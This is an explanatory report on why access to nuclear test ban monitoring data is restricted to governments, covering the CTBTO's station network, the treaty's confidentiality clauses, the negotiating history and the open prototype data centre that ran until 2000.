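# Restrictions on public and scientific access to nuclear test ban monitoring data

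## The test ban treaty, its monitoring network and the data it produces

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), an international body in Vienna, runs a worldwide network of instruments for detecting nuclear explosions, called the International Monitoring System (IMS). The network operates day and night, and nearly everything it records is unrelated to bombs, including earthquakes, whale song, exploding meteors and, after a reactor accident, fallout. Governments pay for this, and the 2025 budget was $139 million, according to the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). Governments also receive the recordings, but the public cannot simply download them. Outside scientists can get selected data only under a contract with the CTBTO, for an approved study.

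Access to the monitoring data is restricted by rules that go back to the CTBTO's *Annex 9, Decision on access to IMS data and IDC products* (1998). Bandwidth is not the obstacle, since the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts the average traffic on the network's own communication links at 36 gigabytes a day, which would fit on an inexpensive memory card. The rules are easier to understand with some knowledge of what the treaty bans and what happens to a recording after it leaves the station.

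### A treaty that is not in force

Article I of the *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (CTBTO, 2022) commits each member state not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The ban covers every environment and sets no minimum size, so even a tiny nuclear explosion breaks the treaty, although no network can detect a tiny explosion as well as a huge one.

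The United Nations General Assembly adopted the treaty in September 1996. Thirty years later it is still not in force, because it requires ratification by 44 named states that took part in the last stage of the negotiations and had a nuclear power or research reactor at the time. Nine of those ratifications are missing. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (The Korea Times, 2026) lists the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel, which have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have done neither; and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023. Support among other states is close to universal. Tonga's ratification in July 2026 brought the count to 188 signatories and 179 ratifications, according to the CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026).

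Until the treaty enters into force, a state that suspects a test cannot request an on-site inspection, in which a team would search the area where the explosion may have taken place. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) warns that without inspections, very small tests at the old test sites might escape notice, and one state might accuse another with no agreed way to settle the matter. For now, the network's recordings are the main evidence the treaty system can provide, which makes access to them more important.

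The body known as the CTBTO is formally a Preparatory Commission for an organization that does not yet exist. The signatory states set up the Commission in November 1996, and all of them belong to it. It sets policy, and an international staff, the Provisional Technical Secretariat, carries it out. In mid-2025 the Secretariat had 340 staff members from 92 countries. Under the founding resolution (CTBTO, 2022), the Commission should take all its decisions by consensus, and the chairman must put off any vote for 24 hours. A handful of objecting governments can therefore make widening access slow and awkward, even if they cannot always prevent it.

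### What the stations record

The treaty provides for 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. By the end of 2025, the Secretariat had certified that 293 of the stations met its technical specifications, and it had also certified 14 of the laboratories. The table breaks the stations down by technology, using counts from the CTBTO's annual report. The last column shows the share of data that certified stations delivered in 2024, taken from the CTBTO's background document.

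| Technology | Stations planned | Certified, end of 2025 | Data availability, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic, primary | 50 | 45 | 88% |
| Seismic, auxiliary | 120 | 110 | 84% |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 | 85% |
| Infrasound | 60 | 54 | 98% |
| Radionuclide | 80 | 73 | 96% for particles, 87% for gases |

Seismic stations record ground shaking, including any caused by an underground nuclear test. The primary stations send their recordings to Vienna continuously, while the auxiliary stations send theirs only on request. Both record mostly earthquakes, along with mine and quarry blasts.

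Hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans. Eleven are enough because sound travels thousands of kilometres under water. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* specifies six stations with hydrophones (underwater microphones) and five "T-phase" stations, which are seismometers on land that detect the tremor when a sound wave in the sea strikes the shore. The stations regularly record whales and undersea earthquakes. A faulty cable at Diego Garcia left a gap in coverage of the Indian Ocean until 2026. The CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired* (2026) announced that the repair gave the system full hydroacoustic coverage for the first time.

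Infrasound stations measure small changes in air pressure caused by sound too low for people to hear. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces such sound, and so do meteors, volcanoes and storms.

Seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound recordings are collectively called waveform data. They can show where and when an event happened, and often whether it was natural, but they cannot reliably show that an explosion was nuclear. Radionuclide stations can supply that proof by sampling the air and measuring its radioactivity. All of these stations collect particles. The treaty also provides for noble gas equipment, mainly to detect xenon, at 40 of the 80 stations, because gas can seep out of an underground test even when the particles stay trapped in the rock. By the end of 2025, 26 of the 40 noble gas systems had been certified.

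Reactors and medical isotope factories also release xenon, so an analyst has to know what is normal for a place before calling a detection unusual. In 2025 the CTBTO was running three movable gas detectors in Japan to study this background. The stations are also sensitive enough to measure the spread of the plume after a reactor accident.

Seismic results arrive much sooner than radionuclide results. A seismic wave takes about twenty minutes to reach the far side of the Earth, and the instrument's digital signal reaches Vienna seconds later. Radioactive debris travels with the wind and can take days or weeks to reach a station. The station then has to draw a large volume of air through a filter, let the natural short-lived radioactivity on it decay, and count gamma rays for long enough to reveal faint peaks. Sampling, measurement, transmission and automatic processing take at least two days,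 according to the CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, and an expert-reviewed report follows about three days after sample collection.

### From the station to the government

When a distant tremor reaches the primary seismic station at Lahti in Finland, the station records the ground motion and adds a GPS time stamp and a digital signature, which lets the recipient check that nobody has altered the signal. It sends the record over a closed network of satellite, mobile and land links to the International Data Centre (IDC) in Vienna, the part of the Secretariat that receives, analyses and stores the recordings. At this stage the record is raw data, a wavy line with a time attached. The raw data from a radionuclide station are a gamma-ray spectrum, a chart of how many rays of each energy the detector counted. The IDC passes raw data on to member states in near real time, before anyone in Vienna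 has interpreted them.

Software at the IDC then looks for signals in each station's data separately and tries to work out which signals from different stations belong to the same event. It issues three automatic lists of events. The first comes out an hour after the event and uses data from the primary seismic and the hydroacoustic stations. The second, at four hours, adds infrasound data and any data the IDC has requested from auxiliary stations. The third, at six hours, adds data that arrived late. Lahti's signal is of little use by itself, and each additional station makes the estimated location more precise. For North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, 22 stations contributed and the location had an uncertainty of 880 square kilometres. For the sixth and much larger test, in 2017, 189 stations contributed and the uncertainty was 109 square kilometres.

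Automatic lists contain mistakes, so analysts review and correct them. In 2025 the member states' technical working group approved a machine-learning program, NET-VISA, to produce the list the analysts start from. The corrected list is the Reviewed Event Bulletin, which comes out within two days and gives the time, place, depth and magnitude of each event. It covers all events, including ordinary earthquakes, and includes no judgment on whether any of them was a bomb.

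The next step is event screening, in which the IDC applies standard tests to the bulletin and sets aside events that look natural or non-nuclear. One test is depth, since many earthquakes start far deeper than anyone can drill a hole for a bomb. An annex to the Protocol lists the characteristics that the tests may use, and a state can also ask the IDC to apply the state's own criteria. An event that remains after screening is not necessarily a suspected test, since the data may have been too limited to rule it out. Still, a list of events that the IDC could not set aside is politically far more sensitive than a seismogram, and the access rules reflect this. Under the CTBTO's *Procedures for Access to IMS Data and IDC Products by Contractors* (2022), even scientists whom the Secretariat has hired to improve the system do not get screened bulletins.

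Member states can access all the data, raw and analysed, usually through a National Data Centre, an institution that each state names to receive and study them. Most are earthquake institutes or radiation agencies with other duties. Norway's is NORSAR, a seismological research institute. The CTBTO supplies free analysis software called "NDC in a box" so that a centre with a small staff can reanalyse the data itself and combine them with recordings from its own national stations.

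### Who may log in

Access belongs to the state, which grants it to named people. According to the CTBTO's *Secure Web Portal*, a state nominates its authorised users on an official form, which must come from its diplomatic mission to the CTBTO or its designated contact point. A university seismologist cannot apply independently and needs the government's nomination.

An undated CTBTO page, written in about 2013 judging by the recent events it mentions, gives the limits as 6 institutions and 28 users per state. It is uncertain whether these limits still apply in 2026. In August 2025 there were around 2,000 authorised users from 153 states, an average of about 13 per state, which is well below the limit of 28. If that limit still applies and all 188 signatories used their full allowance, about 5,300 people could log in.

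The number of users has grown slowly, from 808 at the end of 2006, according to an old annual report that the CTBTO (2022) keeps online, to just over 1,500 when the undated page appeared. Their use of data has grown faster. One streaming service for seismic data delivered an average of 600 gigabytes a month in 2024 and three times as much by the end of 2025.

All signatory states have the same right to the monitoring data, but they do not use it equally. In August 2025, 34 of the 187 signatories had no access at all, and others had access but made little use of it. No rule bars these states from the data, but some have neither the staff nor the computers to run a data centre. Since 2022 the Secretariat has helped 17 states set up or revive one, including, recently, Somalia and Latvia.

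### Who decides what an event was

The Protocol leaves the final judgement on whether an event was a nuclear explosion to the member states, not the Secretariat, and the CTBTO describes its own task as giving them what they need to make it. This spares the Secretariat's international staff from accusing one of the governments that employ them. It also explains why the system distributes raw data, since states need more than the Secretariat's summary to judge for themselves. But governments make these judgements internally, using records that most outsiders do not have, and the treaty's confidentiality clauses protect some of these records.

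In practice, the line between reporting data and judging events is less clear than the Protocol suggests, because the head of the Secretariat answers journalists' questions. In April 2026 Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, reported that Robert Floyd, the Executive Secretary, had rejected claims on social media that two tremors in northern Iran in late 2024 were secret nuclear tests. On 6 February 2026 he had responded to an American allegation that China carried out a test on 22 June 2020. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), a commentary from the Japan Institute of International Affairs, reports him as saying that the network had detected no event that day with the characteristics of a nuclear test explosion, and that later analysis had not changed this. Taken literally, this statement describes the data and leaves the judgement to states, but most newspaper readers will have taken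 it as a verdict on whether China had carried out a test.

In a second, more guarded statement on 17 February, Floyd said the network had in fact detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at the time in question (CTBTO, 2026). Both were far below the level at which the system can identify a nuclear test, which is equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT, or roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb. Floyd said nobody could confidently determine the cause from these data alone.

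## What the treaty says about confidentiality, and why governments withhold the data

The test ban treaty does not clearly forbid the CTBTO from publishing its monitoring data. Its access clauses give governments a right to all the data and do not mention the public. Its confidentiality clauses protect certain kinds of information, but an ordinary earthquake recording does not easily fit any of them. The limits on outside access come mainly from decisions member states made in 1998 and 2000, when the network was still under construction.

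### The clauses on confidentiality and access

Article II, paragraph 6, of the treaty requires the CTBTO to verify compliance in the least intrusive way that still works, ask states only for the information it needs, and "take every precaution" to keep confidential what it learns about "civil and military activities and facilities".

Paragraph 7, in the CTBTO's online version of the text, requires each state to "treat as confidential and afford special handling to" data that it "receives in confidence from the Organization", and to use such data only in connection with its rights and obligations under the treaty. The drafters would not have needed the words "in confidence" if they had meant everything the organization distributes to be confidential, but they included no test for deciding which data a state receives in confidence. The organization, which its member states control, has to decide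 that. The wording also leaves it unclear whether a government may publish data it has received, a question that came up again during the Fukushima accident in 2011.

Article IV, paragraph 14(e), complicates this reading. It requires the Secretariat to make all data, raw and processed, available to all "States Parties", the states bound by the treaty once it is in force. It also makes each of them responsible for using the monitoring data in accordance with Article II, paragraph 7. Paragraph 7 applies only to data received in confidence, and the cross-reference does not change that wording, although a government that favours secrecy could argue that it brings all the network's data under the confidentiality rule. The cross-reference probably shows that the drafters expected some monitoring data to be confidential, but it does not specify which.

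Paragraph 8 of Article IV requires that information the organization obtains during verification about civil and military activities and facilities be protected. Paragraph 9 makes information from the verification system available to all States Parties, subject to paragraph 8. How much of the data paragraph 8 covers depends on what was recorded. Xenon from a medical isotope factory certainly relates to a facility and a quarry blast arguably does, but an earthquake under the middle of the Pacific does not.

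The treaty's confidentiality rules are much more detailed for on-site inspections. Under paragraph 63, an inspected state gets 48 hours to comment on the draft report and point out information that it considers irrelevant and does not want circulated outside the Secretariat. Article IV has no similar procedure for a state to remove a recording from the monitoring network's data. This suggests that when the drafters wrote about confidentiality, they were thinking much more of inspectors at military sites than of seismometers.

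Paragraph 14(f) of the treaty promises States Parties "equal, open, convenient and timely access to all stored data", and paragraph 18 gives each of them a right to all data made available to the IDC. "Open" here means that the organization may not inform some governments while withholding data from others, not that the data must be freely available on the internet, as a modern reader might assume.

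### Two readings of the clause on science

Article IV, paragraph 10, is the clause most favourable to scientists. It prohibits interpreting the treaty as "restricting the international exchange of data for scientific purposes". The clause is a single sentence and could be read narrowly or broadly.

On a narrow reading, paragraph 10 protects the scientific exchange that goes on outside the treaty system. Seismologists were sharing recordings across borders before the treaty existed. In 1995 a panel of the US National Research Council described a worldwide earthquake monitoring system with thousands of contributing stations, and expected the test ban network to borrow many of its auxiliary stations from existing research networks. Without paragraph 10, a host state might have argued that such a station had to stop sharing its data when it joined the treaty's network. On this reading, the paragraph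 rules out that argument but does not oblige the CTBTO to give data to anyone. The wording supports this reading, because it prohibits an interpretation of the treaty and does not grant access. Where the treaty does grant access, in paragraphs 9, 14 and 18, the recipients are always states.

On a broad reading, paragraph 10 applies to the confidentiality clauses, because they are themselves provisions of the treaty, and it covers the network's data, because it refers to "data" without excluding the network's own. If the Secretariat cited those clauses to refuse data to a seismologist, it would be interpreting the treaty in the way paragraph 10 prohibits. Seismological associations, which have passed resolutions calling for open access, have an obvious interest in this reading. But it leaves paragraph 8 with little effect. The noise of a submarine's engine is scientific data to an oceanographer,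 so military activities would have very little protection if any scientific purpose were enough to override confidentiality.

The narrow reading is right that outsiders have no right to the data, but the broad reading is also right that the treaty is a weak reason to withhold earthquake recordings. Under either reading, the member states could publish most of the seismic data now without amending the treaty, but they have chosen not to.

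### What the negotiators argued about

Public access was not a major dispute when the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva negotiated the treaty between 1994 and 1996. Rebecca Johnson, a researcher who reported on the talks as they happened, counts only three major disputes over the monitoring system in her history *Unfinished Business* (2009). China wanted the system to include satellites and detectors for electromagnetic pulses, the United States wanted the data centre to do little analysis, and Russia made a late demand for extra stations near test sites. The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) lists five areas of contention over verification as a whole, and public access is not among them either.

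The dispute over the data centre was about equality between governments. The United States, the only country that had run a prototype, wanted the centre to list detected events, distribute and archive the data, and leave all interpretation to individual states. The G-21, a group of non-aligned countries, feared that this would exclude most states, which could not afford to analyse so much data themselves. The group wanted reports that were easier to use and included at least a preliminary identification of clearly natural events. The IDC's event screening now gives these countries much of what they asked for.

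China and Pakistan also raised the issue of equality when they opposed using "national technical means", which include spy satellites and intercepted communications, as evidence of a violation. Only a few countries had such capabilities. China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, said that relying on them would put most states in "an extremely unequal position", and contrasted them with the "relatively objective and just" international network. The treaty allows states to use national technical means, but the argument helps explain why the clauses on access place such strong emphasis on equal treatment.

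Some governments did want secrecy, though mainly from inspectors. According to the Acronym Institute, China, India, Pakistan, Russia, Israel and several G-21 countries worried that others would abuse inspections for political harassment or to spy on military facilities. China eventually secured a rule that at least 30 of the 51 members of the future Executive Council must approve an inspection.

Johnson writes that some states were also wary of having stations close to sensitive facilities, while others were keen to host one. In January 1996 Russia proposed four additional seismic and radionuclide stations near the main test sites of the nuclear powers, complaining that its site at Novaya Zemlya was more closely watched than the American site in Nevada. China objected that its site at Lop Nor was already more closely monitored than the global average. The negotiators settled the matter by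 moving one planned seismic station from California to Nevada, and another, in Kazakhstan, closer to the Chinese border. Neither history describes any of these governments demanding that the recordings be kept from the public.

Scientists expected the data to be accessible. In 1995, the National Research Council panel wrote that people broadly recognised access as "highly desirable", and recommended that the ongoing trial of the monitoring system include a way to distribute its data. The international group of experts behind the trial was still considering its policy on access.

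### The decisions of 1998 and 2000

The treaty gives its rights of access to States Parties, and there are none until it enters into force. In the meantime, the Preparatory Commission has had to make its own rules. The CTBTO's *Draft decision on access to IMS data and IDC products* (1998) is dated 9 November, and the CTBTO's record of the final version is dated 13 November. The decision's title restricts it to "the period of the Preparatory Commission", which has now lasted 30 years.

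In practice, a state needs only to sign the treaty to get the data. In a 1998 press release, *CTBT offers signatory states additional benefits*, the CTBTO promised all signatories "equal and timely access to all data". But the treaty text reserves the rights of access for states that have ratified it.

There was no separate policy for scientists until the Commission's 13th session, which Disarmament Diplomacy's *CTBTO PrepCom Meeting* (2000) dates to 20 and 21 November 2000. The policy is part of the CTBTO's *Annex 2 to the report of the 13th session* (2000), a report by Working Group B, the body in which the member states discuss verification. The CTBTO's later procedures for contractors quote the main passages. These passages explain that the Secretariat was still developing the monitoring system and might want help from scientific organizations, which might in turn need data. They do not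 mention giving scientists data for their own research.

A contractor may therefore have only the data it needs for its task, and may use them only to help develop the monitoring system or for other purposes stated in the contract. Access ends with the contract. The contractor may present results at conferences and in journals, but may include only as much data as the findings require, and should not pass the data on to anyone else. The CTBTO now offers contracts for other research on much the same terms.

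The policy also withholds IDC products for "specific verification cases". The procedures, which the Commission attached to the report of its next session, extended this exclusion to every bulletin that incorporates event screening, so scientists can obtain the ordinary bulletin but not the screened one.

The quoted passages contain restrictions but no reasons for them. Since the Commission should decide by consensus, the governments needed to agree only on the restrictions, and each could have had its own reason for them.

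### The host state's claim to the data

Under Article IV, paragraph 17, the states hosting the stations own and operate them. The paragraph does not mention ownership of the recordings, so the idea that the host owns those too is an inference from its ownership of the instruments. Any of the 89 host governments could easily take that view. According to the CTBTO, 50 of them had signed an agreement or arrangement with the Commission about their stations by the end of 2025, and 42 of these agreements or arrangements were in force.

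American practice before the treaty shows that hosts' wishes can keep data closed. The US Air Force ran a network for detecting nuclear tests, partly on foreign soil, and the National Research Council found it "almost entirely closed" to outsiders. Agreements with the host countries were one reason. But some of the secrecy probably had less to do with the hosts than with the habits of a military organization that had no reason to share. Some unclassified data not covered by such agreements were also unavailable. The Air Force had no responsibility for earthquake science, and its system had no provision for distributing data. When the Air Force compiled its list of events, it also mixed its recordings with classified information, which made the list classified even if most of the underlying data were not.

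The strength of a host's claim to the data also depends on who pays for the station. Under the treaty, the CTBTO pays to set up and run the primary seismic, hydroacoustic, infrasound and radionuclide stations, unless the host chooses to pay for construction itself. The host normally pays the running costs of the 120 auxiliary seismic stations. These hosts have the best financial claim to their data, but as Johnson notes, most of their stations were already part of national or academic networks, where sharing recordings was often routine. The case for national ownership is much weaker for a xenon detector that all the member states have paid for.

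If ownership were the only concern, the CTBTO could publish the data from each station whose host country agreed. Hosts that objected would have no obvious claim over data from other countries' stations.

### Submarines, reactors and isotope factories

The treaty's protection of civil and military activities is the strongest basis for secrecy. Instruments that can detect a nuclear explosion also detect many other things, some of which a government or company may have good reasons to keep private.

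The military case for withholding data is strongest for the hydroacoustic stations. The CTBTO said in a 1998 press release that these stations would detect ships and could help locate submarine accidents. A navy might well worry that they could also reveal submarines on normal operations. This is a plausible inference, but neither the treaty text nor the negotiating histories attribute that worry to a particular government.

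For xenon detectors, the worry is more likely to be commercial. A series of measurements downwind of an isotope factory could help a competitor work out when the factory was operating. If the source were a reactor that made plutonium for weapons, the same measurements could have military value. Paragraph 14(e) gives some support to these interests by requiring states to use the monitoring data in line with paragraph 13, which is meant to prevent the treaty from hampering peaceful nuclear energy.

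Withholding seismic data is harder to defend on these grounds. A seismometer records quarry blasts, and if it is close to a military base it may record explosions there too. But seismologists operate thousands of other instruments and make the recordings from many of them public, so withholding the data from one more instrument conceals little unless it is unusually sensitive or unusually close to the explosions. The case for withholding infrasound data falls in between, because infrasound can reveal rocket launches and large accidental explosions, and fewer public instruments would reveal them anyway.

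However, other governments already receive the data. Russia and China have the same right to the network's hydroacoustic recordings as the United States and Britain, so keeping them from oceanographers does not hide submarines from rival navies. Restricting public access makes more sense for an isotope factory, because its competitors are companies, which don't have the access that governments do. Even then, delaying release by a few months might remove most of the data's commercial value without permanently excluding scientists.

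### Helping a cheat to hide a test

One argument for withholding the recordings is that publishing them would make cheating easier. A state planning a secret test could use them to see which stations were broken and how much background noise there was at the others, then choose a day when the network was less likely to detect the test.

A version of this argument came up in the negotiations, but for a different purpose. The Acronym Institute reports that the United States, Russia and several European states thought that if verification relied on the international network alone, a cheat could too easily calculate its chances of detection and design an explosion accordingly. Their solution was to allow evidence from national intelligence as well, so that a cheat could never be sure what others might detect. They were not asking for the network's data to be secret, so applying their reasoning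 to public access is an inference.

It is also a rather awkward one, because any state that has signed the treaty can study the network's noise and outages from the inside. Secrecy can only hinder states that have not signed. That still has some value, since India, Pakistan and North Korea, the only countries known to have tested since the treaty opened for signature in 1996, have not signed it. However, all three announced their tests, and a state that wants its explosion to be noticed has little use for information about the network's weak points.

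The CTBTO publishes much of what a state planning a secret test might want to know. Its public documents give average data availability for each technology, and it announced the long gap in coverage at Diego Garcia. Its annual report for 2025 lists individual stations, including radionuclide stations in China and Russia, that needed urgent purchases because they had stopped working adequately or were at risk of doing so. The report came out the following year, so it would be little help in choosing a day for a test. Publishing the recordings after a similar delay would carry a similarly small risk.

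The argument that releasing data would help a country hide a nuclear test is reasonable for current xenon data but poor for last year's seismic recordings. Such a country can already estimate seismic noise in most regions from public seismometers. It would find it harder to learn how much xenon is normally in the air at a given station, which affects how large a leak could pass as factory pollution. The network also has far fewer xenon detectors than seismometers, so losing one can matter more.

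### How many events could the public misread?

Governments may also have worried that outsiders would mistake an ordinary event for a nuclear test. A newspaper, for example, could cause a diplomatic dispute by reporting a quarry blast in the CTBTO's data as a possible test. This too is an inference, since the negotiating histories do not record any government giving it as a reason for closing the data. But the exclusion of screened bulletins from the contractor rules makes most sense if governments had a similar concern, and the IDC's statistics give an idea of how serious the problem could be.

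*Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB*, by Villagrán, Mialle and Graham of the IDC, compares 25 years of the Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB) with the screened version (SSEB). Screening first sets aside events below magnitude 3.5 as too small to consider. For larger events, the software tries to calculate three scores: one for depth, one based on underwater sound, and one that compares two measures of magnitude. The magnitude comparison is useful because an earthquake usually produces stronger waves along the Earth's surface than an explosion of the same size.

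A positive score on any of the tests screens an event out. If the software cannot calculate any score, it records the data as insufficient. If it calculates at least one score but none is positive, the event counts as "not screened out". The IDC also calculates a score from seismic waves recorded nearby, but the member states' working group decided not to use that score because it might screen out a real explosion.

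The Reviewed Event Bulletin contained 34,849 events in 2024, about 95 a day. The table applies the typical shares that Villagrán and colleagues derived from recent years.

| Result of screening | Share of events | Events a year | Events a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened out as natural or non-nuclear | 32% | 11,150 | 30 |
| Too small to consider | 35% | 12,200 | 33 |
| Insufficient data | 19% | 6,600 | 18 |
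| Not screened out | 14% | 4,900 | 13 |

The figure in the last row is 34,849 × 0.14, or about 4,900 events, divided by the 366 days of 2024, which gives 13 a day. The share varied from 12.3 to 14.7 per cent between 2012 and 2024, which would mean 12 to 14 a day. About 65 events a day remain on the screened bulletin, because it also includes events that were too small to consider and those with insufficient data.

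Almost none of the events that are not screened out are nuclear tests. From 2012 to 2024 the IDC's analysts recorded about 469,000 events, of which 14 per cent, or roughly 66,000, were not screened out. North Korea carried out four nuclear tests in that time, and no other state is known to have carried out any. Even if all four were among the 66,000, one picked at random would have had about a one in 16,000 chance of being a nuclear test.

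A daily public list of 13 events that the CTBTO "could not rule out" as explosions would therefore help anyone who wanted to accuse a country of testing. The problem is less serious for larger events. Villagrán and colleagues show that the share not screened out falls from about 20 per cent just above magnitude 4 to 5 per cent above magnitude 6. But a small nuclear test would be among the smaller events, where the uncertainty is greatest.

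These numbers are a good reason to withhold the screened bulletin, or at least to explain it very carefully, but a poor reason to withhold the seismograms. People already misread public earthquake data, as the rumours about the 2024 tremors in Iran showed, and more recordings could help independent seismologists correct such mistakes. There is also little sign that governments are well prepared to read the screened bulletin themselves. It has only 15 subscriptions for automatic delivery, compared with 117 for the ordinary bulletin. The IDC's training courses for National Data Centres do not cover how event screening works, although Villagrán and colleagues call it a very important process for verification.

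Radionuclide data are easier to misread than seismic data. The CTBTO describes the global background of radioactive xenon as "highly variable" and has run an EU-funded project since 2008 to understand it better. If specialists with all of the data need that much help, a member of the public looking at a single measurement has little chance of telling a bomb from an isotope factory. They might also assume that any amount of radioactivity is a danger to health. There is a case for publishing such measurements with an explanation of what is normal at the station, but this would take more staff and money than publishing the numbers alone.

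### Access as a reward for signing

The CTBTO has openly presented the data as a benefit of joining. In the title of its 1998 press release, it promised signatories "additional benefits", and the text described how the recordings could improve knowledge of the weather and help warn aircraft of volcanic eruptions. It is an inference that outsiders are denied the data to keep membership attractive, but a natural one, since a government is less likely to sign a treaty for data it can download for free.

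Access to the data probably mattered more as a reward for signing in 1998 than it does now. Nearly every government has signed, so few are left to attract, and 34 of the 187 signatories still had no access to the data in August 2025. The value of the data also varies by technology. Non-members can find plenty of seismic recordings elsewhere, so the CTBTO's are not much of an inducement. Xenon measurements and deep-ocean recordings are scarcer and might be worth more to them.

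Restricting access to the data gives states that have signed the treaty no incentive to ratify it, because signatories are already entitled to all of the data. Six of the states whose ratification the treaty still needs are signatories, including the United States, China and Russia.

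## The prototype data centre that was open to everyone until 2000

Before the member states' access rules took effect, the monitoring system ran as a trial for five years. A prototype of the International Data Centre (IDC) in Arlington, Virginia, collected and analysed recordings from around the world and put the results on its website, where anyone could read them. The trial is the best evidence of how an open monitoring system works, and it gives some idea of what outsiders lost when it ended in 2000.

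### The trial in Arlington

The Group of Scientific Experts, which advised the Conference on Disarmament from 1976 to 1996, had already tried two simpler systems. In 1984 its member countries exchanged readings by telex. For six weeks in 1992 they also sent short stretches of recordings to four data centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington. The four sets of results were very hard to reconcile, so the experts concluded that a single centre would be better. North and Stead add in *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center* that rapid political changes had by then removed the old objections to sending continuous recordings in real time. North directed the Arlington centre that housed the prototype, so he had a stake in this account of its achievements.

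The prototype began full-scale operation on 1 January 1995 with continuous data from more than 50 seismic stations. It added underwater sound and radionuclide data in 1996 and infrasound in 1998. More than 200 facilities and 50 countries contributed over the five years. Analysts checked the results by hand, and by 2000 they were rejecting about half of the events the software proposed.

The centre issued a Reviewed Event Bulletin for every day until 20 February 2000, apart from one week in May 1995 when its database failed. The bulletins listed 99,212 events, or about 53 a day, compared with 95 a day in 2024. The US Department of Defense paid for the work. Its 1997 budget for developing the data centre was about $20 million, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997).

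### What outsiders could see

According to North and Stead's chronology, the prototype's web pages were "available to all" from 13 January 1995. An automatic service also answered e-mail requests for data, and users could subscribe to bulletins and, from 1997, to the recordings.

The website seems to have opened before a policy on outside access was settled, since the National Research Council panel found the question still undecided later in 1995. The openness may therefore have come more from the habits of the scientists who built the centre than from a decision by governments, which would help explain why it did not last.

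Some of what the centre published would have interested a state planning a secret test. From January 1999, visitors to the website could choose an hour and see a map of the smallest event the network could have detected in each part of the world, along with a map of which stations were working. NORSAR's *Global Seismic Threshold Monitoring* (1999) gives the example of the morning of 4 March 1999, when a magnitude 5.8 earthquake in the Celebes Sea badly reduced the network's ability to detect smaller events nearby and some stations were also down. The people running the trial evidently accepted the risk of helping such a state. Only about half of the planned stations were reporting, so it would have had many gaps to exploit even without the maps.

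Outsiders may also have been able to see the results of event screening, which the CTBTO now withholds even from scientists it has hired. North and Stead list event screening, from July 1998, among the changes to what the centre distributed. They mention no diplomatic dispute caused by a member of the public misreading the data, but a technical paper might well leave one out.

The prototype's data from the trial included 13 nuclear tests, including tests by India and Pakistan in 1998, according to Porth's article for the US State Department, *Prototype Center Paves Route for Monitoring Test Ban Treaty* (1999). An independent analysis in the journal *Science* strengthened the system's reputation by concluding that the prototype had monitored the explosions of 11, 28 and 30 May 1998 effectively and on time.

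In the same article Richard Gustafson, the American official in charge of the project, said that the centre distributed its data with "complete transparency" and that all of the data were on its website. He also said that every state had a right to the software, the raw data and the processed data, and that once the treaty was in force the data would be available to all its parties. He was describing two arrangements, a temporary one open to the public and a permanent one that would be open to governments.

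### How the data improved earthquake catalogues

Two organisations compile the main worldwide earthquake catalogues. The US Geological Survey (USGS) publishes its catalogue relatively quickly, while the International Seismological Centre (ISC) in Britain publishes a fuller one about two years after the events. Both rely on readings that other institutions send them. A reading gives the time a seismic wave reached a station and sometimes the size of the wave.

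To locate an earthquake, an analyst has to work out its latitude, longitude, depth and time. Two or three readings often fit too many possible answers, so they go unused. The prototype supplied readings from quiet, well-placed stations. Many of these were arrays, which are groups of seismometers that together show the direction a wave came from. Adding a few of the prototype's readings to the unused ones could be enough to locate the earthquake.

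The prototype's readings also made it easier to calculate magnitudes. For distant earthquakes, seismologists often use the body-wave magnitude, *mb*:

*mb* = log₁₀(*A*/*T*) + *Q*

Here *A* is the amplitude of the ground motion in the first wave to arrive, *T* is the wave's period, and *Q* is a correction for the earthquake's distance and depth. A station that reports only an arrival time helps locate the earthquake but not calculate its magnitude. The prototype gave *A* and *T* for nearly every first wave it detected from a distant event.

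North and Stead plot the number of events with an *mb* value in the USGS catalogue for each year from 1990 to 1998. The curves for 1990 to 1994 lie close together, and the number of events jumps in 1995, when the USGS began using the prototype's readings. Some of the additional events were earthquakes that nobody could have located without these readings. Others would have been in the catalogue anyway, but without a magnitude. North and Stead do not separate the two groups, so the graph overstates the number of newly discovered earthquakes.

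The ISC also benefited. Since 1974 it had searched leftover readings for earthquakes that no other agency had reported. After the prototype started, the ISC found far fewer of these, especially in the southern oceans, because the prototype had usually found them first. The prototype's analysts also looked for waves that had bounced off the surface above an earthquake, which give a good indication of its depth. Without such evidence, catalogues often list a standard depth such as 33 kilometres.

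The prototype almost certainly caused most of this improvement, since the change in the USGS catalogue was sudden and the mechanism is clear. It is much less certain that public access caused it. The data and the public website both arrived in January 1995, so the prototype never ran at full scale with its results closed. The USGS also took part in the trial and supplied some of its data, so it might have received the bulletins even if nobody else had. The jump in 1995 shows the value of giving readings to the people who compile catalogues, which can be done without a public website.

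### The closure in 2000

The IDC in Vienna took over producing bulletins and distributing data on 20 February 2000. CTBTO's *International Data Centre marks the 100,000th event* gives the following day as the start of data distribution to the signatory states.

The restrictions in Arlington came almost eight weeks later. On 14 April the prototype introduced a secure web server for products dated after 20 February, and on 21 April it restricted e-mail requests for the same products. North and Stead list both steps as routine technical changes and do not give a reason for either step or for the delay. Because the restrictions applied only to later products, the five years of earlier bulletins probably remained open.

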